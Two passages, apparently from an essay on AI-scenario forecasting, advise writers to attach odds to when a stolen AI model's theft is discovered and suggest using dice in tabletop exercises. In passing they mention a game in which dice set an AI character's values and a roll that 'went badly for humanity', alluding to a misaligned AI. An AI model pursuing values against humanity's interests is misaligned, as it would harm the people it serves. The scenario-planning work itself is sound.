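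Writers could also give rough odds for the event and name the most likely branch they left out. For example, they could say in one sentence that they gave prompt discovery a 60% chance and otherwise expected Washington to learn of the theft from DeepCent's progress. Dean's supplement already has most of the figures needed. To check a draft, they can delete the alarm and see what else changes. Developments that remain, such as DeepCent's faster research, follow from the theft, while those that disappear, such as the cyberattacks, follow from its discovery and should have lower odds.

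Exercises can leave discovery of the theft to chance. The AI Futures Project's game already uses dice to decide what the AI character values, and when Adler played it, the roll went badly for humanity. A facilitator could do the same for the theft, telling only the Chinese players about it at the start. If a round stands for three months and the median time to discovery is 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases, the chance of discovery in each round is about 40%, or a roll of one to four on a ten-sided die. Until then, the American players would have to decide how far to trust a rival's sudden progress. A second roll could determine whether the evidence they eventually get points to the right country. Running some sessions without a theft would show whether the cyberattacks happen anyway.
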